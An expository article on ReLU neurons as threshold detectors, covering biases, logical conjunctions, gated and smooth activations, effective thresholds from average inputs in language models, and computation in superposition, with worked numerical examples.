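# ReLU Neurons as Threshold Detectors and the Sparsity of Neural Network Activations

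## ReLU neurons, biases and activation vectors

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the constants inside the neurons until the network does its task well. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the most common rules for a neuron's output. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

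Because a ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input passes some threshold, it resembles a switch that is off below that threshold. In trained networks, most ReLU neurons are off for most inputs. Both points matter to researchers trying to explain what a network computes or change its behaviour, because a neuron that is off adds nothing to the network's answer for that input.

### One neuron, then a layer of three

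Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the inputs, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the weights and b for the constant, which is the bias. The neuron first computes its pre-activation,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training fixes the weights and the bias, and after that only the inputs vary. The neuron fires when its output is above zero, which happens exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds −b. That value, −b, is the threshold. A bias of −2 therefore means a threshold of 2. A positive bias means a negative threshold, and such a neuron fires even when every input is zero.

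A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs but have different weights and biases. The table shows the calculations for a layer of three neurons, A, B and C, with the input (1, 0.5, 2).

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Threshold | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
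| C | 0, 3, −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neuron B outputs zero because its weighted sum of 1.5 is below its threshold of 2. Neuron C fires despite its negative weighted sum because its positive bias outweighs it. The list of outputs, (1.5, 0, 0.5), is the layer's activation vector for this input. The activation pattern records only which neurons fire (on, off, on). The vector's activation sparsity is the share of its entries that are zero, here one in three.

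Small changes to the input usually change the activation vector but not the pattern. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, neuron A's output rises by 0.2 because its weight on that input is 2. Neuron B moves closer to its threshold without reaching it, and neuron C is unaffected. Larger changes can alter the pattern too. Doubling the whole input to (2, 1, 4) doubles the weighted sums to 5, 3 and −1 but does not change the biases. The outputs become 4, 1 and 0, so neuron B now fires and neuron C, whose pre-activation is exactly zero, no longer does.

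As long as the pattern of active neurons stays the same, the layer is a linear function, and each output is either a weighted sum plus a constant or zero. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) describes a whole network of ReLU neurons in these terms. The input determines which neurons are active, and the computation is linear on that subset. The network is nonlinear only because different inputs can activate different neurons. Three neurons allow at most eight patterns and n neurons at most 2ⁿ, so a ReLU network amounts to a very large collection of linear models that share one set of weights.

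### From all-or-none units to graded ones

The idea of a neuron with a threshold is much older than the ReLU's popularity. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) proposed a mathematical neuron based on what physiologists then knew of nerve cells. A fixed number of excitatory synapses had to be active within a short window for the neuron to fire, and a single active inhibitory synapse prevented firing. The neuron was "all-or-none", so stronger excitation did not produce a stronger impulse. In modern notation, its output is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

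McCulloch and Pitts chose this form because it let them treat each neuron's firing as a true-or-false proposition and a network of neurons as an expression in logic. They also considered a milder kind of inhibition, in which an active inhibitory synapse raises the number of active excitatory synapses needed for the neuron to fire. They proved that networks with either kind of inhibition can do the same things, apart from differences in timing. A negative weight in a modern neuron acts in the milder way, because it subtracts from the sum and enough positive input can offset it.

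The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) points out that the networks of 1943 did not learn. Somebody had to choose their connections and thresholds. Frank Rosenblatt's trainable networks, the perceptrons, followed from 1958, and in 1960 Bernard Widrow expressed the threshold as a bias. "The weighted sum exceeds θ" and "the weighted sum plus b exceeds zero, with b = −θ" are the same condition, but in the second form training can adjust b like any weight.

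However, the step from 0 to 1 is awkward for training. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error, so it needs small changes in a weight to produce small changes in the output. A step function's output changes only at the threshold. From the late 1980s, researchers mostly used smooth S-shaped functions, which rise gradually from a low value to a high one and level off at both ends.

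The ReLU instead solves the problem by keeping a definite threshold and making the output proportional to how far the input exceeds it. An input that passes the threshold by 3 gives three times the output of one that passes it by 1. Alston Householder used this function in 1941 in a mathematical theory of nerve fibres, two years before the all-or-none neuron of McCulloch and Pitts. Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, simulated layers of ReLU units on a computer as a first step towards a machine that could recognise handwritten characters. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits Fukushima with introducing the ReLU, although Householder had used it earlier.

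*Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010) shows how closely the graded unit is related to the all-or-none unit. Nair and Hinton start with a binary unit that is more likely to turn on as its total input rises. They then imagine unlimited copies of it with the same weights but increasingly negative biases, offset by −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on, so that each copy has a higher threshold than the last. For a total input of 3.2, the first three copies are probably on and the rest probably off, so about three are on. The expected number of copies that are on is very close to log(1 + eˣ), where x is the total input before the offsets. This smooth curve is near zero for negative x and near x for positive x, and max(0, x) approximates it with a sharp corner. A ReLU's output can therefore represent a count of the thresholds its input has passed.

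The extra information was useful. Nair and Hinton trained classifiers with 4,000 units in one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) on images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. Their error rates on the test images were 23.0% with binary units and 17.8% with rectified units. When they first trained the layer to model the images without labels, the error rates fell to 18.7% and 16.5%. Nair and Hinton also noted that rectified units preserve relative intensities. If every bias is zero, brightening an image by some factor multiplies every output by that factor and leaves the activation pattern unchanged. The three-neuron layer above lacks this property because its biases are not zero.

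Glorot and his coauthors extended the case to deeper networks. They compared ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, and with softplus, the smooth curve log(1 + eˣ), on four image datasets. They suspected that ReLU's hard zero might hinder learning, because no gradient passes through a neuron that is off, and they included softplus to test this. In networks trained only on labelled examples, ReLU had the lowest test error on all four datasets.

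### The MLP block of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. It alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token's vector separately. The model's neurons are in the MLP blocks.

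Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the formula for the original version:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Here x is one token's vector, written as a row. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of biases. The expression max(0, xW₁ + b₁) is a layer of ReLU neurons like the one in the table, and its value is the token's activation vector. The matrix W₂ then turns the activation vector into a vector of the same length as x.

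It helps to write the same formula one neuron at a time. Let rᵢ be the i-th column of W₁ and oᵢ the i-th row of W₂, and let bᵢ be the i-th entry of b₁. Then

MLP(x) = b₂ + Σᵢ max(0, x·rᵢ + bᵢ) oᵢ.

Each neuron has a read vector, rᵢ, and a write vector, oᵢ. The dot product x·rᵢ measures how far the token's vector, x, points along the read vector. If it exceeds the neuron's threshold, the neuron adds its write vector, scaled by its activation, to the block's output. Otherwise, the neuron adds nothing. Removing a neuron that is off for a given token therefore leaves the block's output for that token unchanged, while removing one that is on subtracts its scaled write vector.

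The base model in Shazeer's experiments uses token vectors with 768 entries and has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. It has 12 layers for processing input text and 12 for producing output text, which gives 73,728 MLP neurons in total.

Shazeer's experiments left out the bias vectors, following the code of an earlier model, T5. A neuron without a bias fires whenever x·rᵢ is positive, so its threshold is zero. It can still have a nonzero threshold in effect, because if x has nearly the same value along some direction for every token, the neuron's weight on that direction acts as a bias. The model stores no separate number for this threshold, so it has to be worked out from that weight.

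### Gated MLPs

Most language models in use today have replaced the ReLU block with a gated one. In a gated MLP each neuron has two read vectors in place of one. The formula is

MLP(x) = (φ(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u)W_d,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and φ is a smooth function. The first projection, through W_g, acts as a gate on the second, through W_u. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, call φ(xW_g) the gate vector, xW_u the up-projection vector and their product the intermediate vector. The intermediate vector is the counterpart of a ReLU layer's activation vector, because its entries are what scale the neurons' write vectors, the rows of W_d.

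Most models use SiLU (also called Swish) or GELU for φ. SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both are close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, but they differ from ReLU in between. Neuron B in the table had a pre-activation of −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, SiLU into about −0.19 and GELU into about −0.15. Even at −5, SiLU gives −0.03. Exact zeros are therefore rare, and a smooth neuron has no definite off state, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before they can say that one "fires".

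The gate also makes a single neuron harder to interpret. A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector or leave it out, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, because the up-projection can be negative. A small gate value also does not guarantee a small output. For example, a gate value of −0.19 multiplied by an up-projection of 3 gives −0.57.

Shazeer based the change on experiments. He trained versions of one model to fill in missing stretches of text, with equal parameter counts and computation. A gated block has three matrices and the older block has two, so he cut the gated block's neurons from 3,072 to 2,048. He compared the versions by log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the missing text a higher probability.

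| MLP block | Log-perplexity after full training |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Gated, with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gated, with SiLU | 1.636 |
| Gated, with GELU | 1.633 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the gating. ReLU and GELU perform almost equally without a gate, but the smooth functions beat ReLU by about 0.01 when a gate is added. Shazeer ran each full training only once, and repeated shorter runs of the same design typically varied by a few thousandths, so the order of the last three rows is less certain than the gap between gated and ungated blocks. He offered no explanation for the success, attributing it to "divine benevolence". The design still spread, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the openly available models that use the SiLU version. It describes the theoretical reasons for the design's success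 as still poorly understood.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpreting a network means connecting its weights and activations, which are numbers, with things that people can name. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French" or "this word is inside a quotation". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly it represents the feature.

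Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several apparently unrelated features, such as French text and chemical formulas. An observer cannot determine from such a neuron's activation alone which of these features is present. In the simplest arrangement, every feature would instead have its own neuron.

Superposition is one proposed reason for this. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add when one feature is read out. Interference stays small as long as few features are active at once.

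## How a bias turns a ReLU neuron into a detector of conjunctions

### Two yes-or-no features

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), with positive weights a₁ and a₂. The four possible inputs have weighted sums of 0, a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂. The neuron fires when the sum exceeds the threshold, −b, so for given weights the bias b determines which inputs make it fire.

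The neuron computes AND if it fires when both features are present and is silent otherwise. Neither weight may exceed the threshold alone, but their sum must:

max(a₁, a₂) ≤ −b < a₁ + a₂.

The input with neither feature needs no condition of its own, because its sum is zero and the threshold is positive. For OR, either feature must be enough to make the neuron fire, and the empty input must not be:

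0 ≤ −b < min(a₁, a₂).

The table shows what a neuron with weights 2 and 3 does as its bias becomes more negative and its threshold rises.

| Threshold −b | The neuron fires when |
|---|---|
| below 0 | always |
| from 0, below 2 | at least one feature is present (OR) |
| from 2, below 3 | the second feature is present, with or without the first |
| from 3, below 5 | both features are present (AND) |
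| 5 or more | never |

The third row disappears if the weights are equal. The simplest AND neuron has weights of 1 and a bias of −1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with this neuron in its theory of how networks compute logical functions.

| x₁ | x₂ | Pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
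| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a bias of −1, the output equals the truth value of "x₁ and x₂", so later layers can use it directly. However, an input with only one feature present is exactly at the threshold, so if interference raises that feature from 1 to 1.05, the neuron outputs 0.05 instead of 0. A bias of −1.5 is safer, because the neuron then fires exactly when both features are present, as long as each is off by less than 0.25. The output for a true conjunction falls to 0.5, but doubling the length of the write vector compensates for this.

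The AND neuron therefore needs input in which each feature's value is close to 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues make this precise by requiring that some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, stays within a small error ε of the feature's true value on every input. They contrast this with the weaker, more common requirement that a hyperplane separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, which allows the gap between the two groups to be arbitrarily small. They prove that in some such cases even an MLP layer cannot make the conjunction separable by a hyperplane.

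### Counting features and ruling them out

The same reasoning extends to n features with weights of 1. The weighted sum is then the number of features present, and the neuron fires when at least k of them are present if

k − 1 ≤ −b < k.

For example, with five features of weight 1 and a bias of −2.5, the neuron fires when three, four or five features are active, and its output is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 respectively. If k is the number of active features needed to fire, the neuron computes OR when k = 1 and AND when k = n. If the weights are unequal, it computes AND when the threshold is less than the sum of all the weights but at least that sum minus the smallest weight.

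The more features a conjunction has, the less error the neuron can tolerate in each. With the threshold halfway between n − 1 and n, the neuron is guaranteed to be correct only if the errors in all n features add up to less than 0.5, so each error must be less than 1/(2n). This limit is 0.25 for two features and 0.05 for ten. The construction by Hänni and colleagues uses small thresholds. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on every feature in a random subset, so it fires when at least two of those features are present, and many conjunctions can share it.

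A negative weight can make a neuron require a feature's absence. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when the first feature is present without the second and 0 for the other three input combinations, so it computes "A and not B". It needs no bias because the negative weight is enough to cancel the positive one. With both a negative weight and a bias, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) fires when A and B are present and C is absent. In a neuron with more positive inputs, however, enough of them could outweigh the negative weight and make the neuron fire even when C is present.

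### The threshold as a hyperplane

The inputs for which the pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The neuron fires only for inputs on one side of it. For x₁ + x₂ − 1, the hyperplane is the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the neuron fires at (1, 1) but not at (0, 0). Changing the bias shifts the line but keeps its slope, which depends only on the ratio of the weights.

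On the side of the hyperplane where the neuron fires, the output is the distance from the hyperplane multiplied by the length of the weight vector. The point (1, 1) is 0.71 from the line and the weight vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the output is 1, as in the table. The point (2, 2) is three times as far away and gives 3. Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves the hyperplane in place, so it changes how strongly the neuron fires but not which inputs make it fire.

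Unlike a step unit's output, this graded output measures how far the input is past the threshold. It does not identify which features were responsible, since (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) all give the same value. Two ReLU neurons can approximate a step. If s = x₁ + x₂, the difference ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) rises from 0 at s = 1 to 1 at s = 2 and then stays at 1. Larger weights make the rise steeper.

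How much information the graded part carries in a trained network has to be measured. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) compares the on-off states of eight neurons in one MLP block of a language model with their continuous activations. The on-off states were enough to predict which tokens the block treats most nonlinearly.

### A single strong feature

Features in a trained network can vary in strength. A text, for example, can be more or less formal. Suppose that the first feature has strength 2.5 and the second is absent. The AND neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 then outputs 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 it outputs when both features are present with strength 1. A stronger response is therefore not necessarily better evidence that both features are present.

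Raising the threshold to 2.5 silences the neuron on this input, but it also silences it on (1, 1). No other choice of weights and bias helps if either feature can reach strength 2 by itself. Silence on (2, 0) and (0, 2) means that

2w₁ + b ≤ 0 and 2w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by 2 gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so the neuron is also silent on (1, 1). Geometrically, (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two points, so if both lie on the silent side of a hyperplane, (1, 1) does too.

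Two changes can partly prevent a strong feature from activating the neuron by itself. If only the first feature can exceed 1, and it never exceeds 2.5, weights of 0.4 and 1 with a bias of −1 keep the neuron silent for either feature alone and give an output of 0.4 on (1, 1). An earlier layer can also cap each feature at 1, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and pass the capped values to an ordinary AND neuron. This adds two neurons per feature and one layer of depth. The theorems of Hänni and colleagues cover only yes-or-no features, which they list as a limitation.

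A ReLU neuron with a negative bias activates when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold set by the bias. It detects a conjunction only if no single feature, and no other combination of features, can exceed that threshold.

### Exclusive-or

Some functions are out of reach even for yes-or-no features. Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two features is present. A neuron that computed it, with weights w₁ and w₂ of any sign, would have to meet four conditions:

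- silent on (0, 0): b ≤ 0
- firing on (1, 0): w₁ + b > 0
- firing on (0, 1): w₂ + b > 0
- silent on (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so no such neuron exists.

A single neuron can compute fourteen of the sixteen true-or-false functions of two features, including conjunction. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, which is true when the features agree. Two neurons can compute XOR together. One computes "x₁ and not x₂", the other computes "x₂ and not x₁", and the next layer adds their outputs to get ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

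### Neurons that fire by default

A neuron with a positive bias fires unless features with negative weights turn it off. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) fires only when neither feature is present, so an output of zero means that at least one of them is. If no input can bring the weighted sum below the threshold, the neuron always fires and outputs a linear function of its inputs.

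"By default" means here that the input is zero, but a language model's MLP blocks hardly ever receive a vector of zeros. A more useful baseline is the average input. Write x = μ + δ, where μ is the average over a large body of text and δ is how far the current token's vector differs from it. For a neuron with read vector r, the pre-activation is

r·x + b = r·δ + (r·μ + b).

The term in brackets is the same for every token and acts as a bias on the part of the input that varies. This effective bias can have the opposite sign from the stored bias b, so b alone does not determine whether a neuron is on or off for typical text.

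### Thresholds without a bias term

If b is zero or missing, the effective bias is r·μ. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs and the third is always 1. With weights 1, 1 and −1 and no bias term, it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the AND neuron from before. Mathematicians have long treated a bias as a weight on a constant input, and Hänni and colleagues use this convention to shorten their notation.

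This matters because the usual gated MLP has no bias term. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured where thresholds come from in trained models. He mainly studied Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model whose MLP neurons use GELU and do have biases. For each neuron he computed both parts of the effective bias. The table gives the median of each quantity over the neurons in a layer, so the rows do not add up exactly.

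| Layer | From the average input, r·μ | Stored bias, b | Effective bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.535 | −0.027 | −1.568 |
| 10 | −1.226 | −0.022 | −1.250 |
| 14 | −1.091 | −0.021 | −1.115 |
| 22 | −1.130 | −0.018 | −1.149 |

The average input typically contributes about 50 times as much to a neuron's threshold as the stored bias does. A typical neuron needs more than one unit of evidence beyond the average input before its pre-activation turns positive, although its stored bias alone would put the threshold close to zero. Only 0.5 to 1.4% of the read vector's squared length lies along the direction of the average input, which leaves the rest free for features.

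Tuomi also tested the effect of changing the average component. At layer 10, about 1% of activations normally exceed 0.5. Removing the part of each token's vector that lies along the average direction raised this by 8.6 percentage points, and doubling that part lowered it by 0.9 points. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 points. When he moved the removed part onto a random direction instead of deleting it, firing rose almost as much as after deletion, so the direction matters, not just the size of the vector. These changes had no effect on an untrained copy of the model. By the same arithmetic, adding a fixed vector v to a layer's input shifts each neuron's bias by r·v, and some methods for editing behaviour use this effect.

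The calculation gave similar results for other models. The part of the threshold that came from the average input was 15 to 18 times the stored bias in GPT-2-medium and 38 to 43 times in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama, whose gates have no biases, it supplies the whole threshold. Tuomi followed a smaller Pythia model through training and found that the stored biases always stayed below 0.04 in magnitude, while the part from the average input grew to between 0.84 and 0.95 in the first 4,000 steps. The network never relied on its bias terms, which may explain why designers can leave them out with little effect.

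The exception is OPT, the only family with ReLU neurons that Tuomi tested. OPT models also have a large inhibiting component in the average input, but the normalisation layer before the MLP block adds a learned constant that cancels it almost exactly, leaving an effective bias 40 to 130 times weaker than in the other models. Tuomi cannot tell whether ReLU or something else about OPT is responsible. His evidence for this kind of threshold so far comes from GELU and SiLU networks, and most of the interventions were on Phi-2 alone.

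An effective bias also varies with the average it comes from. Tuomi compared the average direction for ordinary prose with the average for other inputs, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 for new prose and 0.76 to 0.84 for computer code. A neuron's threshold can therefore be somewhat different on code than on prose.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave earlier evidence that networks build their own constants. It reported a handful of enormous values in the token vectors of many models. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their averages changed almost nothing, as expected of a bias. These values occur on only a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, and act mainly through attention.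 In Phi-2 they are distinct from Tuomi's average direction, but in the gated SiLU models he examined, they occur in the same coordinates as that direction's largest entries.

### What normalisation does to the threshold

Before an MLP block reads a token's vector, most transformers normalise it. The common method RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which one can count as part of the weights. A neuron with a bias then fires when r·x/σ + b > 0, or

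r·x > −bσ.

With a negative bias, the threshold on the original vector rises in proportion to σ, which depends on every entry, including those the neuron gives zero weight. Suppose the AND neuron, with a bias of −1, adds the first two of four entries. For the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), σ = 1 and the neuron outputs 1. The vector (1, 1, 5, 3) has the same first two entries, but σ = 3, so dividing by σ reduces each of them to 1/3. Their sum is about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 1, so the neuron outputs 0.

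If the threshold comes from a constant entry in the input instead of a bias, normalisation scales it along with the other entries. For example, suppose a neuron has weights of 1, 1, −1 and 0 and no bias, and the third input entry is the constant. After normalisation, the neuron outputs 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0.38 for (1, 1, 1, 5), so it fires on both. If neither the layer nor the normalisation has a bias, σ affects how strongly a ReLU neuron fires but not whether it fires, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

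Some models appear to use σ to adjust the overall scale of the entries. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined a few fixed entries that are large on nearly all tokens. The learned constants for these entries are tiny, for example 0.006 where the mean is 1, so the entries have little direct effect on the neurons. But they enlarge σ, which scales down all the other entries. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately, the models trained less stably and ended with a higher loss.

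The vectors in Phi-2 become about five times longer between layers 2 and 28. The average component grows at nearly the same rate, so it keeps a stable share of the vector, and the effective bias stays in a narrow range after normalisation. Tuomi found that repeating a single token over and over breaks this stability by making σ 8 to 15 times larger. At layer 24, the average component that reaches the neurons falls from 7.1 to 1.0, and the share of positive activations rises from 9% to 79%. Tuomi attributes the rise to the lost inhibition, but dividing by σ shrinks every part of the vector by the same factor, so whatever made the vector so large must also play a part. The effect disappears when the repeated sequence has four tokens instead of one, so natural text is unlikely to cause it.

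### Smooth units

Much of the analysis also applies to GELU and SiLU units without a gate. Both functions increase for positive inputs, so a positive cut-off on the output corresponds to a specific cut-off on the pre-activation. For example, if a neuron counts as firing when its GELU output exceeds 0.5, its pre-activation must exceed about 0.67, so the weighted sum must exceed −b + 0.67. The conditions for AND and OR hold with this threshold in place of −b, and XOR remains impossible.

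*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) shows that GELU is the average of many hard gates. Each gate passes its input z unchanged if z is at least T and outputs zero otherwise, where T is a random threshold with a standard normal distribution. ReLU is the case in which T is always zero, and SiLU results when T has a logistic distribution. The random threshold also explains why GELU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero. At z = −0.5, T is below z 31% of the time, and the gate then passes −0.5, so the average output is about −0.15.

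A smooth unit acts more like a switch when its pre-activations are larger in magnitude. A GELU neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs −0.16, 0, 0 and 0.84 on the four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs. With the weights and bias ten times larger, it outputs almost exactly 0, 0, 0 and 10. Rossi trained a small image classifier with a related function, whose random threshold lies between −1.25 and 1.25. About 89% of the pre-activations fell in that band, where the unit is neither fully closed nor fully open, so a threshold describes such a network's neurons only loosely.

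### Gated units

According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), a gated neuron's gate largely determines whether the neuron is active, and its up-projection determines the size and sign of its output. The idea of a neuron as a threshold detector therefore applies to the gate. In the bias-free models that Tuomi examined, the gate's threshold comes entirely from the average input.

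Multiplication gives a gated neuron a second way to detect a conjunction. If the gate reads feature A and the up-projection reads feature B, with no bias, the activation is SiLU(x₁) · x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of A and B. This is 0.73 when both strengths are 1 and zero when either feature is absent. A feature of strength 2.5 alone, which would falsely activate the ReLU detector, therefore gives zero here. The neuron can also compute XOR with SiLU(x₁ + x₂) · (2 − x₁ − x₂), provided that a constant component of the input supplies the 2. This product is positive when exactly one feature is present with strength 1, and zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

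Gerstner and Schütze found signs of this arrangement in the weights of 12 models. In most neurons the two read vectors are nearly at right angles, so the neurons respond to two different directions. In several neurons that they studied closely, both directions related to the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. For example, if the gate's read vector is (1, 0) and the up-projection's is (0, 1), both are fairly close to (1, 1). A neuron with these vectors and a hard gate has a positive activation in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a ReLU neuron without a bias fires in half of it. One double-checking neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" and responded most strongly after "Oh", in a context where "Oh, well" made sense. They chose examples that were easy to interpret, so the examples do not show how common double checking is.

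SiLU complicates this because it returns small negative values for negative inputs. With a gate pre-activation of −1 and an up-projection of −1, the activation is +0.27, so the quarter of the plane where both are negative also produces weak positive activations. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in which SiLU's negative values matter. The neuron usually makes the word "again" less likely, but when "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's activation and makes the word more likely.

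Gates also differ in how much they act like switches. For pre-activations near zero, SiLU(z) is roughly z/2, so the neuron multiplies its two projections. If the gate's pre-activation is usually far below zero, the neuron does almost nothing until some feature pushes the gate up, much like a threshold detector. Tuomi places gated neurons on a continuum between these two behaviours, depending on how far the average input pushes the gate's pre-activation below zero. The median effective bias in the layers he sampled ranged from −4.14 to −0.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only from −0.21 to −0.07 in TinyLlama. The bilinear MLP is at the multiplicative end of the continuum, because it applies no activation function to the gate and multiplies the two projections directly. Nothing in it corresponds to a neuron switching on, but *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that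 it still performs competitively.

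## How one neuron can serve many conjunctions

A layer that used one AND neuron for every pair of features would soon run out of neurons. A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 features and 499,500 for 1,000. The 3,072 neurons in an MLP block of Shazeer's base model could cover all the pairs of only 78 features. But if few features are present at once, each neuron can help detect many conjunctions, and a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons. Researchers call this "computation in superposition".

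### The Universal-AND problem

Hänni and colleagues study this possibility through a task they call Universal-AND. The input is m yes-or-no features, at most s of which are present at once. A single layer of d ReLU neurons has to make the AND of every pair of features available to later layers. Each pair therefore needs a readout, a fixed weighted sum of the d activations that stays within ε of the AND's true value. The task limits the number of neurons but not the number of readouts, because a later layer can build the readouts it needs into its own weights.

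### Neurons that read random subsets

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. Each feature has the same small probability p of being in a given neuron's subset. The readout for the conjunction of features 1 and 2 is the average activation of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

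Suppose three neurons have subsets that contain both features, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. The table shows their activations and the readout for "1 and 2".

| Features present | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 4} | {1, 2, 5} | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is correct when only features 1 and 2 are present. With features 1 and 3, one of the three neurons still fires, so the average is 1/3 instead of 0. With features 1, 2 and 3, the third feature raises one neuron's activation by 1, so the average is 4/3 instead of 1. All the errors are overestimates because the neurons have no negative weights on features and the readout has no negative weights on neurons.

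The last row shows why the input has to be sparse. Feature 2 is absent, but features 3, 4 and 5 each activate one of the neurons together with feature 1, so the readout is the same as for a true conjunction. If at most three features are present, the false readings never exceed 2/3, so a cut-off between 2/3 and 1 separates them from the true ones.

These three neurons cannot also serve the other pairs. Only the first has both features 1 and 3 as inputs, and it gives the same output for features 1 and 2 as for 1 and 3. Each pair needs its own group that overlaps only slightly with other pairs' groups, which takes many more neurons.

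### Why more neurons and sparser inputs reduce the error

The average size of the error follows from p and s. Suppose a neuron contains both features of a pair, and s features are present.

- If one feature of the pair is present, it brings the neuron exactly to its threshold. Each of the s − 1 other features present adds 1 if the neuron reads it, so the false output averages (s − 1)p.
- If both are present, the s − 2 others add (s − 2)p on average to the correct output of 1.
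- If neither is present, the neuron fires only if it reads at least two of the s features, which gives an average output of roughly s(s − 1)p²/2 when p is small.

With p = 0.05 and s = 5, the average errors are 0.2, 0.15 and about 0.02. Fewer active features or smaller subsets reduce all three, but smaller subsets also make a neuron less likely to contain both features of a pair. On average dp² neurons contain both, which is 25 if d = 10,000 and p = 0.05. Halving p at the same width would leave about six, and an average over six neurons depends heavily on which other features they contain. Keeping 25 neurons per pair while halving p requires 40,000 neurons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons, so the required width grows as 1/ε².

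The number of features matters less. Adding features creates more pairs, some of which will have unusually small groups of neurons or groups that share many other features. To keep the worst pair within the error limit, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, which gives each pair an average of log⁴m neurons, so the groups grow slowly as features are added.

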